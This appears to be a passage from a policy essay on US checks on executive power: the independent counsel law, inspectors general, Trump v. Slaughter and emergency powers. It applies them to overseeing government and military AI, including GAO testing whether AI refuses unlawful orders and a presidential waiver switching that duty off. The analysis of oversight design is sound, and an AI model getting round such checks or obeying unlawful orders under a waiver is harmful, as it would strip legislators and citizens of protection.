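Clinton restored the law while already under investigation. In late 1993 the press and Congress were demanding an outside prosecutor for Whitewater, a failed Arkansas land venture in which he and Hillary Clinton had invested. His attorney general, Janet Reno, resisted at first, reasoning that people who did not trust her to investigate would not trust a prosecutor she chose. In early 1994 Clinton himself asked her to appoint one, and she picked Robert Fiske, a Republican.

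Clinton signed the revived law on June 30, 1994. In his *Statement on Signing the Independent Counsel Reauthorization Act of 1994*, he called it "a foundation stone for the trust between the Government and our citizens" and rejected the Republican charge that it was a tool of partisan attack. He may have meant it, and Democrats had defended the law throughout the Reagan and Bush years. But a president under investigation would also have found a veto very hard to explain. He may have expected the law to change little, since Reno asked the judges to keep Fiske.

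The judges refused because they thought a law meant to keep the attorney general from choosing the prosecutor should not leave her choice in place. They had no complaint about Fiske's work. On August 5, five weeks after Clinton signed the law, they appointed Starr, who had been a senior Justice Department lawyer under Reagan and Bush.

Starr's investigation began with a land deal and grew in steps until it examined the president's sex life. Reno agreed to add the firing of White House travel staff, the misuse of FBI files, and a White House lawyer's testimony to Congress. In January 1998 she agreed to let Starr investigate whether Monica Lewinsky, a former White House aide, and others had obstructed a sexual harassment lawsuit against Clinton. Each step was practical, because Reno had a conflict of interest in all of these matters and the law would otherwise have required her to seek another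 counsel, with a new office and staff.

The law also required a counsel to tell the House about evidence that might justify impeachment. Starr sent his report in September 1998. The House impeached Clinton that December, and the Senate acquitted him in February 1999. Starr's successor, Robert Ray, found too little evidence to charge either of the Clintons over Whitewater. On Clinton's last full day in office, Ray agreed not to prosecute him over the lawsuit. Clinton admitted giving misleading answers under oath, accepted a five-year suspension of his law license and agreed to pay $25,000.

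### What the investigations produced

Maskell and Sullivan count 20 investigations under the law, with a total cost of about $229 million by September 2005. Twelve ended without charges against anyone. Only two of the officials whom the counsels were originally appointed to investigate received lasting convictions. Michael Deaver, a former Reagan aide, received probation and a fine for perjury. Henry Cisneros, Clinton's housing secretary, pleaded guilty to a misdemeanor, and Clinton later pardoned him.

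| Counsel | Main subject | Result | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallinghouse, 1980 | Carter's campaign manager | No charges | $3,300 |
| Seymour, 1986 | Michael Deaver | Deaver convicted of perjury | $1.6 million |
| Walsh, 1986 | Iran-Contra | 7 guilty pleas and 4 convictions, 2 of them later undone | $47.9 million |
| Adams and Thompson, 1990 | Reagan's housing secretary, Samuel Pierce | Pierce not charged, but 11 guilty pleas and 6 convictions of others | $29.4 million |
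| Starr and successors, 1994 | The Clintons | Neither charged, but 14 guilty pleas and 3 convictions of others | $73.6 million |

These figures show that a few investigations shaped the law's reputation. Walsh's and Starr's accounted for more than half the money, and each angered one of the two parties. The figures do not show whether the law was worth having. An investigation that clears an innocent official is still useful, and the figures do not count officials who resist bribes because they fear a prosecutor.

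### Why both parties let it die

Reno had supported the law in 1993, but on March 17, 1999, she told a Senate committee that she had changed her mind (*Statement of Janet Reno*, 1999). She argued, much as Scalia had, that an independent counsel had no other cases, no practical limit on time or money, and a reputation that depended on one investigation. If the investigation found nothing, people would say the counsel had wasted public funds, so the law created a strong incentive to prosecute.

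Reno thought the attorney general's power to remove a counsel was little help, because even investigating a counsel's misconduct would look like interference. She also thought the attorney general's role at the start of the process defeated the law's purpose, because people assumed that a member of the president's cabinet was playing politics whether or not she asked for a counsel. But the Supreme Court had upheld the law partly because of that role, so Congress could not simply eliminate it.

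The record only partly supports Reno's view of the incentives. Twelve of the 20 investigations ended without charges, more than would be expected if counsels had felt compelled to prosecute. William Treanor, who had worked for Walsh, argued from two cases that an independent counsel would not always be more aggressive than a special prosecutor (Treanor, 1998). The lack of limits seems to have done more to lengthen and broaden the largest investigations than to push counsels to prosecute.

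Starr also opposed renewal when he testified in April, but he described a prosecutor with too little power, while Reno had described one with too much. He said the Justice Department could delay help, and no court would make it hurry. Defendants could challenge his jurisdiction, and his office lost 16 months to one such dispute. The president's allies could attack him every day, but he looked like a politician when he answered. A department prosecutor would have had an institution to defend him. Both accounts can be right, because a counsel with unlimited time and money may still have no one to defend him.

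By then the law had few supporters. According to Entin's *The Right Lesson from Watergate* (2012), Democrats were angry about Starr, and many of his critics thought he had proved Scalia right. Republicans had disliked the law since Walsh's investigation, and now they also complained that Reno had declined to seek a counsel to investigate Clinton's and Vice President Al Gore's fundraising for the 1996 election. Fred Thompson, the Republican who chaired the Senate committee, said the law's demise might be Reno's "most notable achievement" (Senate Governmental Affairs Committee, 1999). According to the Federalist Society's *The Independent Counsel* (1999), seven of the 20 counsels had investigated members of Clinton's administration.

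Both parties let the law lapse after each had seen it used against its own president. Each remembered that damage better than the protection the law had given it in opposition. Parties that alternate in power have reason to keep such a check as insurance, but they can stop supporting it if being its target hurts them more than having it available helps.

The law's defenders thought Congress was reacting to one bad experience. Sam Dash, former chief counsel of the Senate's Watergate committee, answered Reno with her own 1993 statement that the public would not have trusted an Iran-Contra investigation supervised by the attorney general. Senator Joseph Lieberman argued that the wounds from the Clinton investigations would heal with time. Even Starr acknowledged that the law had probably deterred some crimes, and that without it a future president might fire a prosecutor and get away with it.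 Public Citizen (1999), an advocacy group that had taken part in the debate over the original law, wanted major reforms before any renewal.

Starr endorsed a suggestion to let the law lapse and reconsider it once tempers had cooled. The law expired on June 30, 1999, without a vote to repeal it. Senators proposed a reformed version that year and again in 2003, according to the Congressional Record (2003), but Congress never passed one.

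### Special counsels since 1999

Reno replaced the law with Justice Department regulations. The attorney general chooses a special counsel from outside the government, sets the subject of the investigation and can overrule major decisions. The attorney general must report any overruled decisions to Congress when the investigation ends, and may dismiss the counsel only for misconduct or other good cause. A later attorney general can revoke the regulations, so a special counsel's position resembles Cox's in 1973. Public Citizen warned at the time that the rules tilted "too far toward Justice Department control".

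For about two decades, they worked better than that comparison suggests. In May 2017 the deputy attorney general appointed Robert Mueller to investigate Russian interference in the 2016 election and possible links to Donald Trump's campaign. Trump told the White House counsel, Don McGahn, to have Mueller removed, but McGahn refused, and Mueller finished in 2019. Joe Biden's attorney general, Merrick Garland, appointed one special counsel to investigate Biden and gave the same status to the prosecutor investigating Biden's son Hunter. That prosecutor won convictions, and Biden then pardoned his son.

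The case of Jack Smith, whom Garland appointed in November 2022, showed how much depends on who wins the next election. Smith obtained two indictments of Trump in 2023. A federal judge dismissed one in July 2024, ruling that Garland had no authority to appoint him. After Trump won the presidency again, Smith dropped both cases against him because department policy forbids prosecuting a sitting president. Smith resigned in January 2025, and later that month the new administration fired more than a dozen officials who had worked for him. That September, Trump publicly urged his attorney general to prosecute several of his opponents.

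A special counsel is of little use against a president whose attorney general will not appoint one. Reviving the independent counsel statute might not solve this, because the Supreme Court moved closer to Scalia's view of presidential power in *Trump v. Slaughter*, its June 2026 decision on the dismissal of independent officials.

### An AI system with unlimited time

An AI system that reported every offense by government officials would be a more extreme version of the prosecutor Scalia feared. It could read all of an agency's messages, it would have unlimited time, and federal law contains thousands of crimes. Its reports would soon include officials of both parties, mostly for minor violations, and both parties would have a reason to switch it off.

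Reno preferred a procedure she had known as a prosecutor in Florida. If a prosecutor there had a conflict of interest, the governor could give the case to another elected prosecutor, who had to fit it into an ordinary caseload and budget. A legislature could similarly limit an AI system by having it report only a few grave kinds of order, such as an order to send troops against the legislature. It could also cap the number of reports each year, as long as the system reported the most serious violations first. Otherwise officials could use up the cap with trivial violations.

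The legislature would also have to decide who received the reports. If they went only to the attorney general, one loyal to the president could ignore them, as the law allowed in the 1990s. Sending them directly to judges would avoid this, though a president might argue that the courts were taking over executive work.

A sunset date would let lawmakers correct a badly designed system, but also let a hostile minority end a good one by blocking renewal. Lawmakers could instead require a public vote every five years and keep the system running unless both chambers and the president agreed to end it.

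## US inspectors general and the president's power to dismiss watchdogs

An inspector general is an auditor and investigator who works inside a government department and reports to both its head and Congress. The one at the Department of Agriculture might check whether food aid reached hungry families, or investigate why a contract went to an official's relative. More than 70 federal bodies now have an inspector general. They are probably the closest thing the US government already has to overseers for its AI. But the president can dismiss the most important of them, and a Supreme Court ruling in June 2026 made it harder for Congress to protect such officials from dismissal.

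### The 1978 Act

The Washington Times (2025) traces the idea of inspectors general to Watergate, after which Congress wanted independent auditors inside the departments. Financial losses were another reason. In early 1978, the inspector general at the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, whose office was only two years old, estimated that the department was losing at least $6.3 billion a year to fraud, abuse and waste. Congress created inspectors general in twelve more departments and agencies that fall.

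Under the 1978 Act, the president appoints each inspector general with the Senate's consent and without regard to party. The head of the department supervises the inspector general but generally may not stop an audit or investigation. Twice a year, the inspector general gives the head a report, which the head must send to Congress within 30 days. The head may add comments but may not change the report. If the inspector general reports a very serious problem, the head must send that report to Congress within seven days. For example, if an inspector general reported to the defense secretary on a Monday that someone had tampered with a military AI system, Congress would have to receive the report by the following Monday.

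In 1977, the Justice Department objected that the inspector general bill would violate the separation of powers by giving officials duties to both the president and Congress. It also objected that requiring the president to tell Congress the reasons for dismissing an inspector general would improperly limit the power to dismiss. Congress kept both provisions. The House passed the bill 388 to 6, and Jimmy Carter signed it on October 12, 1978.

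Carter gave up little by signing the Inspector General Act of 1978. Inspectors general watch the departments, and the White House has none of its own. A president gains from their reports, because a cabinet secretary has a strong reason to hide waste and disobedience from the person who can fire them. The Act therefore seems to limit the president's subordinates more than the president. Carter and his successors could also dismiss an inspector general for any reason, as long as they told Congress why.

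### What the figures measure

The inspectors general's own council reported about $93 billion in potential savings for fiscal year 2023, or roughly $26 for every dollar the offices cost. The offices' investigations also lead to several thousand successful prosecutions in a typical year.

Potential savings can be much larger than the amount the government recovers. If auditors conclude that a company overcharged the government by $100 million and the department agrees, the full $100 million can count as potential savings, even if the department later recovers only $10 million. The department might also have found part of the overcharge without the auditors. The political scientist Paul Light argued in 1993 that inspectors general concentrated on results that were easy to count and did too little to help departments design better programs.

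None of these figures measures how well inspectors general restrain a president. In 2019, Michael Atkinson, inspector general for the intelligence agencies, told Congress about a whistleblower's complaint, which turned out to concern Donald Trump's dealings with Ukraine. The complaint led to Trump's first impeachment but saved no money. An annual total also cannot include unlawful orders that officials never gave because they feared an investigation.

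### Dismissals and the rules that followed

Ronald Reagan dismissed all 15 inspectors general on his first day in office in January 1981. His spokesman said Reagan wanted replacements who were "meaner than a junkyard dog". Members of Congress complained that he was treating the posts as political spoils, and he rehired five of the 15.

In 2008 Congress passed a law requiring presidents to give it 30 days' written notice, with reasons, before removing an inspector general. The next year Barack Obama dismissed Gerald Walpin, an inspector general who had investigated one of Obama's supporters. Obama put Walpin on leave during the notice period and told Congress only that he no longer had full confidence in Walpin. The White House gave a longer explanation after senators objected. Walpin sued, but an appeals court found that the law did not clearly require more detail than Obama had given.

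Trump gave a similar explanation in 2020, when he dismissed Atkinson and the State Department's inspector general. Congress responded in 2022 by requiring a "substantive rationale, including detailed and case-specific reasons", as quoted by Law & Crime.

On January 24, 2025, four days into his second term, Trump dismissed 17 inspectors general in short emails that cited "changing priorities", according to the Washington Examiner's *Federal judge declines to reinstate eight inspectors general fired by Trump*. He did not notify Congress. Eight of the inspectors general sued. The Justice Department's lawyers argued that the president could dismiss inspectors general "at any time and with no preconditions", because the rule requiring notice to Congress was in a separate sentence from the removal power, as reported in AM 920 The Answer's *Federal judge refuses to reinstate eight former inspectors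 general fired by Trump*.

Judge Ana Reyes rejected that argument on September 24, 2025, and found it "obvious" that Trump had broken the law, but she did not reinstate the inspectors general. The plaintiffs had to show irreparable harm, and Bloomberg Law's *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work* (2025) explains that she did not think losing 30 days' work qualified. PYMNTS reports that if she had reinstated them, Trump could have lawfully dismissed them again after sending Congress the notice and reasons. Mark Greenblatt, a dismissed inspector general who had not joined the lawsuit, told Government Executive (2025) that he hoped the ruling would lead to stronger protections.

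The notice rule gives legislators a month to object, but it protects inspectors general only if legislators are willing to make the president regret the dismissal. In 1981 Reagan faced enough anger over his dismissals that he partly reversed them. In 2025 Trump's party controlled both houses, and a few of its senators asked him to explain his dismissals but did not force him to reverse them. He later nominated Anthony D'Esposito, a former Republican congressman, as the Labor Department's inspector general. At many central banks, governments similarly kept the law on independence but appointed political allies.

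Other safeguards depend on inspectors general. For example, IRS employees must tell an inspector general if the White House asks them to audit someone, but the president can dismiss that inspector general too.

### *Trump v. Slaughter*

Congress could try to stop presidents from dismissing inspectors general except for misconduct, but the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) makes such a law much harder to defend. The case concerned the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices. Its five commissioners serve seven-year terms, and a 1914 law let presidents dismiss them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 Trump fired the two Democratic commissioners, including Rebecca Slaughter, whom he had nominated in 2018. He did not accuse them of any of these failings and said only that keeping them was inconsistent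 with his administration's priorities.

The Court had upheld the same law in 1935. Franklin Roosevelt had fired William Humphrey, a commissioner who opposed the New Deal, and after Humphrey died his estate sued for his unpaid salary. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*, the justices unanimously ruled for the estate. They described the commission's work as partly legislative and partly judicial, and concluded that Congress could restrict the president's power to fire commissioners. Congress later created dozens of agencies with similar restrictions.

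On June 29, 2026, the Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor* by six votes to three. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, so the president must be able to dismiss the officials who help exercise it. He cited the First Congress, which accepted in 1789 that presidents could dismiss department heads without the Senate's consent. Roberts considered the FTC to be doing executive work when it writes binding rules, judges companies in its own hearings and sues them in court. He distinguished the Federal Reserve, as the Court did in *Trump v. Cook*, because it resembles the early national banks.

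Roberts also made an argument about voters, as Scalia had in his dissent on independent counsels. If the president controls the executive branch, Roberts wrote, people know whom to blame when it fails, "and whom to fire". He added that independent commissioners do not escape politics, because an agency free of the president often becomes more obedient to Congress. He cited a warning from Charles Pinckney, a delegate to the Constitutional Convention, that an able council would thwart a president and a weak one would let him hide behind it.

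Suppose an overseer whom the president cannot dismiss decides which orders a military AI system refuses, and soldiers die because of a badly written rule. Voters could not remove the overseer, and the president could truthfully say that someone else had made the decision. A president who wanted to avoid blame might even welcome this arrangement.

But voters can punish only the misconduct they discover. Roberts himself quotes Alexander Hamilton's view that the people need to be able to discover it easily. Inspectors general help them do so, and a president who can dismiss one before a damaging report comes out may be less accountable to voters.

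Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson, disagreed with Roberts's account of the history. The Constitution mentions no way to remove an official except impeachment. In her account, the 1789 debate was about whether the Senate had to approve dismissals, and Congress left open whether it could limit the president's reasons for dismissing officials. Since 1887 more than a dozen presidents had accepted agencies like the FTC. Those presidents could still choose the FTC's chair, influence its budget and dismiss commissioners who neglected their duties.

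Sotomayor called the ruling a "bait and switch" because Congress had given these agencies great power on the understanding that the president would not fully control them. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who joined the majority, shared some of this concern. He pointed out that the agencies can still write rules and judge disputes in-house, but now under White House control.

### Inspectors general and *Morrison* after the ruling

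The ruling does not mention inspectors general, and it changed little for those the president appoints, since their only protection was that he had to give notice and reasons for removing them. It mainly affects whether Congress could give them stronger protection. A court might uphold such protection because inspectors general do not write rules for private companies or sue them, and Roberts distinguished those powers from investigating in order to inform Congress. But a court might instead strike it down because they work inside the president's departments and many have agents who can make arrests.

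Even the notice rule is now less secure. Slaughter argued that Congress could reasonably require a president to follow certain procedures before a dismissal, and Roberts replied that her test had no real limit. Reyes, who ruled nine months earlier, did not decide whether the notice rule was constitutional.

The Court cited *Morrison v. Olson*, the 1988 decision that upheld the independent counsel law, without overruling it, so the decision stands for now. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) says the justices left open whether Congress can still protect "inferior" officers, who work under another official instead of reporting directly to the president. The answer may affect the Postal Service's inspector general, whom the service's governors can legally remove only for cause.

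A new independent counsel would be in a weaker position. Roberts treated the decision whether to sue as a core executive power, and the power to prosecute is at least as central. Sotomayor noted that the government's lawyer had not denied that its argument logically extended to inferior officers, and perhaps to ordinary civil servants.

Lower courts have begun to address these questions. *Comey v. United States Department of Justice* (Furman, 2026) concerns the firing of Maurene Comey, a federal prosecutor and the daughter of James Comey, a former FBI director and longtime opponent of Trump. By law, the government may dismiss such prosecutors only to "promote the efficiency of the service", and must first give them notice and a chance to respond. Judge Jesse Furman rejected the administration's claim that the Constitution let it ignore these rules, saying that accepting it would "unsettle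 the very equilibrium of this nation's constitutional system" (Wagner, *Judge*, 2026). In early December, another judge let a dismissed immigration judge's lawsuit proceed (Wagner, *Judge allows challenge to Trump administration’s Article II firing of immigration judge*, 2026).

These cases matter for AI because civil servants would often be the first to notice that someone had changed a system's rules. An engineer who reported the change and lost their job could normally appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board, but the president can now dismiss its members too. The day after *Slaughter*, the Supreme Court declined to review the firing of one member, according to Law360's *Justices Won't Hear MSPB Case After Slaughter Decision*.

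### Who could oversee government AI now

Federal judges serve for life, and only Congress can remove them, by impeachment. Intelligence agencies already need approval from a special court for some kinds of surveillance. A law could require a judge's approval before a military AI system planned any operation inside the United States, and could have the system report its refusals to the same court. But judges mostly wait for others to bring them cases, so someone else would need to check that the system still refused what it should.

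Congress could assign that work to a body of its own. Roberts wrote that Congress may create independent agencies "to assist it with its functions". The Government Accountability Office (GAO) already audits federal programs for Congress, and its head serves a 15-year term and does not answer to the president. The GAO could give the government's AI a set of unlawful orders every month and publish how many the system refused.

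The GAO could report a failure but could not order an agency to correct it. The Supreme Court set this limit in 1986, when it struck down part of a 1985 law meant to balance the budget. The law let the GAO's head determine automatic spending cuts, and the Court held that an official whom Congress can remove may not carry out the laws.

The president may also dispute which bodies belong to Congress. The Copyright Office is part of the Library of Congress, but the administration is trying to remove the office's head, Shira Perlmutter, according to Law360's *Trump Says Copyright Chief Can't Stay In Office Amid Appeal*.

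A board inside the executive branch could still be useful if Congress chose its voting rules carefully. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a minimum number of members, or more than a simple majority, before an agency can act. Suppose a five-member board can have no more than three members from one party and needs four votes to change the list of orders that government AI must refuse. The president could dismiss the two members from the other party, but the remaining three could not change the list.

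The same voting rule would do harm if the board had to approve each report of an unlawful order. The president could then stop every report by dismissing two members. Congress would therefore want refusals and reports to continue automatically, and to require the board's votes only to loosen the rules for them. A president might still fill the empty seats with allies who nominally belonged to another party, but the Senate would have to confirm them. The president could also argue in court that the arrangement takes executive power away from the president.

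Congress may have more leverage through spending. Gorsuch called its control of appropriations the most notable tool it still has for influencing how presidents use the powers it has given them. It is hard for Congress to take back such a power because a president can veto the repeal and needs only 34 senators to sustain the veto. But a majority of either chamber can refuse new money, and the Constitution bars Congress from funding the army for more than two years at a time.

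Congress could fund a military AI system one year at a time, on the condition that the system refuse certain unlawful orders, and review the Government Accountability Office's test results before paying for another year. The independent counsel law lapsed because Congress had to renew it and didn't. With annual funding, the check could be permanent and only the money for the AI would need renewal, so the president would need Congress's agreement to keep using the system. Legislators might still pay for a system that had failed its tests, especially if the president's party controlled both chambers or the country was at war.

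## Escape clauses and emergency powers

When Gordon Brown gave up control of interest rates, he kept a way to take it back. The 1998 law that made the Bank of England independent lets the Treasury give the Bank orders on monetary policy in "extreme economic circumstances". An order lapses after 28 days unless both houses of Parliament approve it, and after three months even if they do. No government used this power in the 2008 financial crisis or in the pandemic.

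The Treasury's power is an *escape clause*, a provision that lets the bound party suspend a limit under stated conditions. Leaders rarely accept a limit without one because they cannot foresee every crisis, and Argentina's collapse showed what can happen without a planned exit. *How Much to Commit to an Exchange Rate Rule* (Cukierman, Kiguel and Liviatan, 1992) points out that stronger commitments carry a heavier penalty when broken, which is a key reason policymakers avoid them. Leaders also have a reason to wait, since they can accept a permanent limit later but can't undo one they have already accepted. But every escape clause weakens the promise, because the people who rely on it have to wonder whether the leader will invent an emergency.

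### How much an exit should cost

An escape clause can preserve most of a promise if using it carries a penalty. In Lohmann's 1992 model, a government appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than it does. This keeps inflation low in ordinary years, but the banker does too little in a recession. The government can override the banker but incurs a fixed penalty for doing so, such as public embarrassment.

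Suppose the banker would make only half of any interest-rate cut the government wants. The government's loss is the square of the shortfall, and overriding the banker adds a loss of 9.

| Cut the government wants | Cut the banker prefers | Government's loss if the banker makes that cut | Cut the banker actually makes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 1 point | 1 | 1 point |
| 6 points | 3 points | 9 | 3 points |
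| 10 points | 5 points | 25 | 7 points |

In a mild recession, the government tolerates a loss of 1. In a deep one, it would lose 25 without an override and 9 with one, so it would override the banker. The banker foresees this and cuts rates by 7 points, which reduces the government's loss to 9 and leaves it nothing to gain from an override. The threat alone changes the banker's decision, so the Treasury's unused power may still influence the Bank of England.

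The penalty for an override has to be high enough to prevent abuse in ordinary years but low enough to allow an exit in a disaster. In the earlier inflation example, a ruler gained 8 by surprising people in an ordinary year. If the penalty were only 5, the ruler would use the override every year, and nobody would believe the promise of low inflation. If it were 30, the ruler would not use the override even in the deepest recession. A penalty between 8 and 25 meets both conditions. No penalty can meet both if the leader gains more from abusing the clause than from using it properly.

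### How governments use emergency powers

A state of emergency is an escape clause for much of a constitution. It usually gives the executive more power and suspends some individual rights. About 90 percent of constitutions provide for one, according to Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt's *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions*. At least 137 countries declared an emergency between 1985 and 2014. At least 125 national governments declared one on health grounds during the Covid-19 pandemic.

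Bjørnskov and Voigt score these provisions on how easily a government can declare an emergency and how much power it then gains, such as the power to dissolve parliament or censor the press. The scores run from 0 to 1, and a higher score means fewer limits on the executive. Democracies and autocracies both average 0.31, so the text of a constitution is a poor guide to which of the two a country is.

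Many constitutions are clearer about how an emergency begins than about how it ends, which Temple University's *Permanent Emergency* calls the "exit problem". In 2017, 81 percent of constitutions with emergency provisions let the head of state declare an emergency, up from 59 percent in 1950. Only 56 percent required anyone else's approval. In another dataset, about 36 percent of constitutions set a time limit and let the legislature decide on extensions, though that was nearly double the share in 1979.

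Bjørnskov and Voigt (2018), in *Why Do Governments Call a State of Emergency?*, found that governments declared more emergencies over natural disasters when the constitution made declaring them easy. Governments with such constitutions did not declare more emergencies over political turmoil, such as riots and terrorist attacks. Emergencies over turmoil were more likely during an economic crisis. A strict procedure may therefore do least to discourage declarations when a leader is most likely to use the powers against opponents.

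The extra powers don't seem to save lives. Bjørnskov and Voigt's *This time is different?* (2021) reviews their earlier finding that natural disasters killed more people where constitutions gave the executive more emergency powers, after adjusting for the number of people affected. Countries under a state of emergency also suffered more terrorist attacks afterward. Governments may declare emergencies when they expect more attacks, so the declarations may not be the cause.

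In *Autocratization by Decree*, Lührmann and Rooney (2020) studied 60 democracies between 1974 and 2016 and found that they were 75 percent more likely to erode during a state of emergency. The same difficulty affects this finding, because some of the countries that declared emergencies were probably already in trouble, though emergency powers are also useful to a leader who wants to weaken a democracy.

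Leaders sometimes break the conditions of an emergency clause. *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali 2022) classified 115 of 853 emergencies, about 13 percent, as unlawful. Autocracies were more likely to break the rules, but *Covid and the Constitution* (Bjørnskov and Voigt 2026) found that during the pandemic unlawful emergencies were more common in democracies than in autocracies.

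Emergencies were also more likely to be unlawful where a second chamber of parliament had to approve them, perhaps because some leaders ignore a procedure they find too difficult. In 2020 Serbia's government banned gatherings of more than 100 people, then argued that parliament could not meet to confirm the state of emergency, although the constitution required its confirmation. Argentina's president, Alberto Fernández, avoided declaring an emergency and issued about 50 emergency decrees instead.

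### The US National Emergencies Act

In 1973 a US Senate committee found about 470 provisions that gave presidents special powers in an emergency, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Emergency Powers* (2019). Emergencies that presidents had declared as far back as 1933 were still in force. Congress responded in 1976 with the National Emergencies Act, which required presidents to declare each emergency formally and name the powers they would use. An emergency would expire after a year unless the president renewed it, and Congress could end it at any time by a simple majority in both chambers, without the president's signature.

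Congress lost that last power because of *INS v. Chadha* (1983). The House had vetoed a decision to let Jagdish Chadha, a student from Kenya, stay in the United States. The Supreme Court ruled such vetoes unconstitutional because a decision by Congress has legal force only if it passes both chambers and goes to the president, like any other law. Congress amended the emergencies act in 1985 to match, so a president can now veto a resolution that ends an emergency. The Niskanen Center points out that Congress now needs two-thirds of both chambers to end an emergency over a president's objection, where it once needed only a simple majority.

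The change decided a dispute between Congress and the president in 2019. Congress had refused to give Donald Trump all the money he wanted for a wall on the Mexican border, so he declared an emergency to build it with military funds. The House voted 245–182 to end the emergency, and the Senate agreed, 59–41. Under the original act, those votes would have ended the emergency. Trump vetoed the resolution, and the House fell well short of the two-thirds it needed to override him.

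The act also directs Congress to consider ending each emergency every six months and provides a fast-track procedure that lets a simple majority reach a final vote, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* (2025). Congress held no such vote before 2019. Presidents can renew an emergency every year by publishing a notice. The oldest one dates from November 1979, when Jimmy Carter froze Iranian government property during the hostage crisis. Trump renewed it in November 2025, according to the Brennan Center for Justice's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act*. Dozens of others are still in force, and one count puts the total at 48 (The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting*).

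Presidents declared about seven emergencies per four-year term between 1981 and the start of Trump's second term, according to a New York Times analysis in The Spokesman-Review. By August 2025 Trump was declaring them much faster. He used two of these emergencies, over drug trafficking and trade deficits, to impose tariffs under a 1977 law that lets presidents regulate imports in an emergency. These tariffs reached 145 percent on most Chinese goods.

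In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), six of the nine Supreme Court justices ruled that the 1977 law does not authorize tariffs. In a part of the opinion that only two colleagues joined, Chief Justice John Roberts repeated a warning from 1952 that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies". He also contrasted Trump's reading of the law with narrower grants of power, such as a trade law that caps a temporary import charge at 15 percent and 150 days.

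The ruling limited what a president can do in an emergency but did not make it harder to declare one. The administration argued that courts could not review the declarations, and the justices decided the case without settling that question. Trump had also used an emergency over Cuba to threaten tariffs on countries that supplied the island with oil. After the ruling he dropped those tariffs but kept the emergency, according to the Leadership Now Project's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*.

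### South Korea's six hours of martial law

South Korea's constitution gives the legislature a much stronger power to end an emergency. The president can declare martial law alone, but must lift it if a majority of all members of the National Assembly demand it, and cannot veto that demand.

President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law on television at about 10:30 p.m. on December 3, 2024. The opposition controlled the National Assembly and had been cutting his budget and impeaching his officials. He claimed to be protecting the country from "anti-state forces". A military decree banned all political activity, including the Assembly's.

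Police closed the Assembly's gates, and some members climbed the fence to get in. Soldiers arrived by helicopter and broke windows to enter the building, while staff blocked the corridors with furniture and sprayed fire extinguishers. At about 1 a.m. the 190 members who had reached the chamber, including 18 from Yoon's party, voted unanimously to end martial law. The soldiers withdrew, and Yoon lifted the order at about 4:30.

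The vote depended on what soldiers did during those first two and a half hours. Kwak Jong-keun, who commanded the army's special forces, testified that Yoon had told him by telephone to break down the doors and drag the members out. Kwak did not carry out the order. Cho Sung-hyun, a colonel in the unit that defends the capital, testified that he had received a similar order and told reinforcements to wait at a bridge instead of coming to the Assembly. Hong Jang-won, a deputy director of the intelligence service, said he had refused to help arrest politicians. Yoon denied ordering the removal or arrest of legislators.

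Many soldiers obeyed orders to deploy, and some occupied election commission offices, but few used much force. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025, it credited the quick vote to citizens who had resisted and to soldiers and police who had carried out their orders passively. Yoon also stood trial for insurrection.

A similar clause had failed in 1980. General Chun Doo-hwan's forces extended martial law to the whole country that May, days before the Assembly was due to discuss ending it, and soldiers kept the members out of the building. The Assembly could use its right to end an emergency only when enough soldiers let it meet, and martial law continued until January 1981.

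### Rising majorities and other designs

In *The Emergency Constitution*, Bruce Ackerman (2004), a constitutional scholar at Yale, proposed a way to make emergencies harder to extend. He was concerned with terrorist attacks, after which a government might want to detain suspects without the usual evidence. The president could act alone for one week, or for at most two if the legislature was not in session. After that, a simple majority could approve the emergency for two or three months. Each further extension would last about two months and need a supermajority of 60 percent the first time, 70 percent the second, and 80 percent from then on.

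In a legislature of 100 members, 21 could therefore end the emergency after about seven months. Under the National Emergencies Act, a president can keep an emergency going indefinitely with the support of 34 senators. Ackerman also expects the rule to restrain presidents from the start, because they know they will soon need their opponents' votes. Legislators who fear looking weak after an attack could support the first extension and oppose a later one.

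Ackerman admits that the rule would not suit a country under constant attack. A minority could also demand unrelated favors in return for its votes, and a president who needs those votes has more reason to hide mistakes. Ackerman would therefore give opposition parties control of the committees that oversee the emergency.

He took part of his inspiration from the Roman Republic, where a consul could appoint a dictator in a crisis but could not appoint himself. The dictator served for at most six months. Rome appointed about 90 over three centuries, and none overstayed. France's constitution has a much looser emergency clause, which Charles de Gaulle used in 1961 against a military revolt in Algeria. He kept the powers for months after the revolt failed.

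| Escape clause | Who declares it | Who confirms it | How long it lasts | Cost to the leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roman dictatorship | A consul | The Senate proposes it first | Six months at most | Someone else takes power |
| France's Article 16 | The president | Nobody | Until the president ends it | Little |
| US National Emergencies Act | The president | Nobody | A year, with unlimited renewals | Little |
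| South Korean martial law | The president | Nobody, but the Assembly can end it | No fixed limit | Yoon lost his office |
| Bank of England override | The Treasury | Both houses within 28 days | Three months at most | Publicly overruling the Bank |
| Ackerman's proposal | The president | The legislature within two weeks | Two or three months at a time | More opposition votes each time |

The most important difference may be what happens if nobody acts. In Ackerman's proposal the emergency ends, so a divided legislature restrains the president. In South Korea it continues until the Assembly votes to end it. American emergencies also expire by default, but the president can renew them without anyone else's consent.

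### A national security waiver for AI

Suppose Congress requires military AI to refuse unlawful orders, but adds a "national security waiver" that lets the president switch this duty off. The president could reasonably defend the waiver. During a missile attack, the system might misread a statute and refuse a lawful order to shoot the missiles down, and there would be no time to ask a court.

If the president alone could declare the waiver and renew it forever, as under the National Emergencies Act, the duty would bind only presidents who wanted to be bound, and it would disappear when the country most needed it. The people who received Yoon's order to drag out the legislators did not carry it out. An AI system under a waiver could have started immediately, and the Assembly might never have held its vote.

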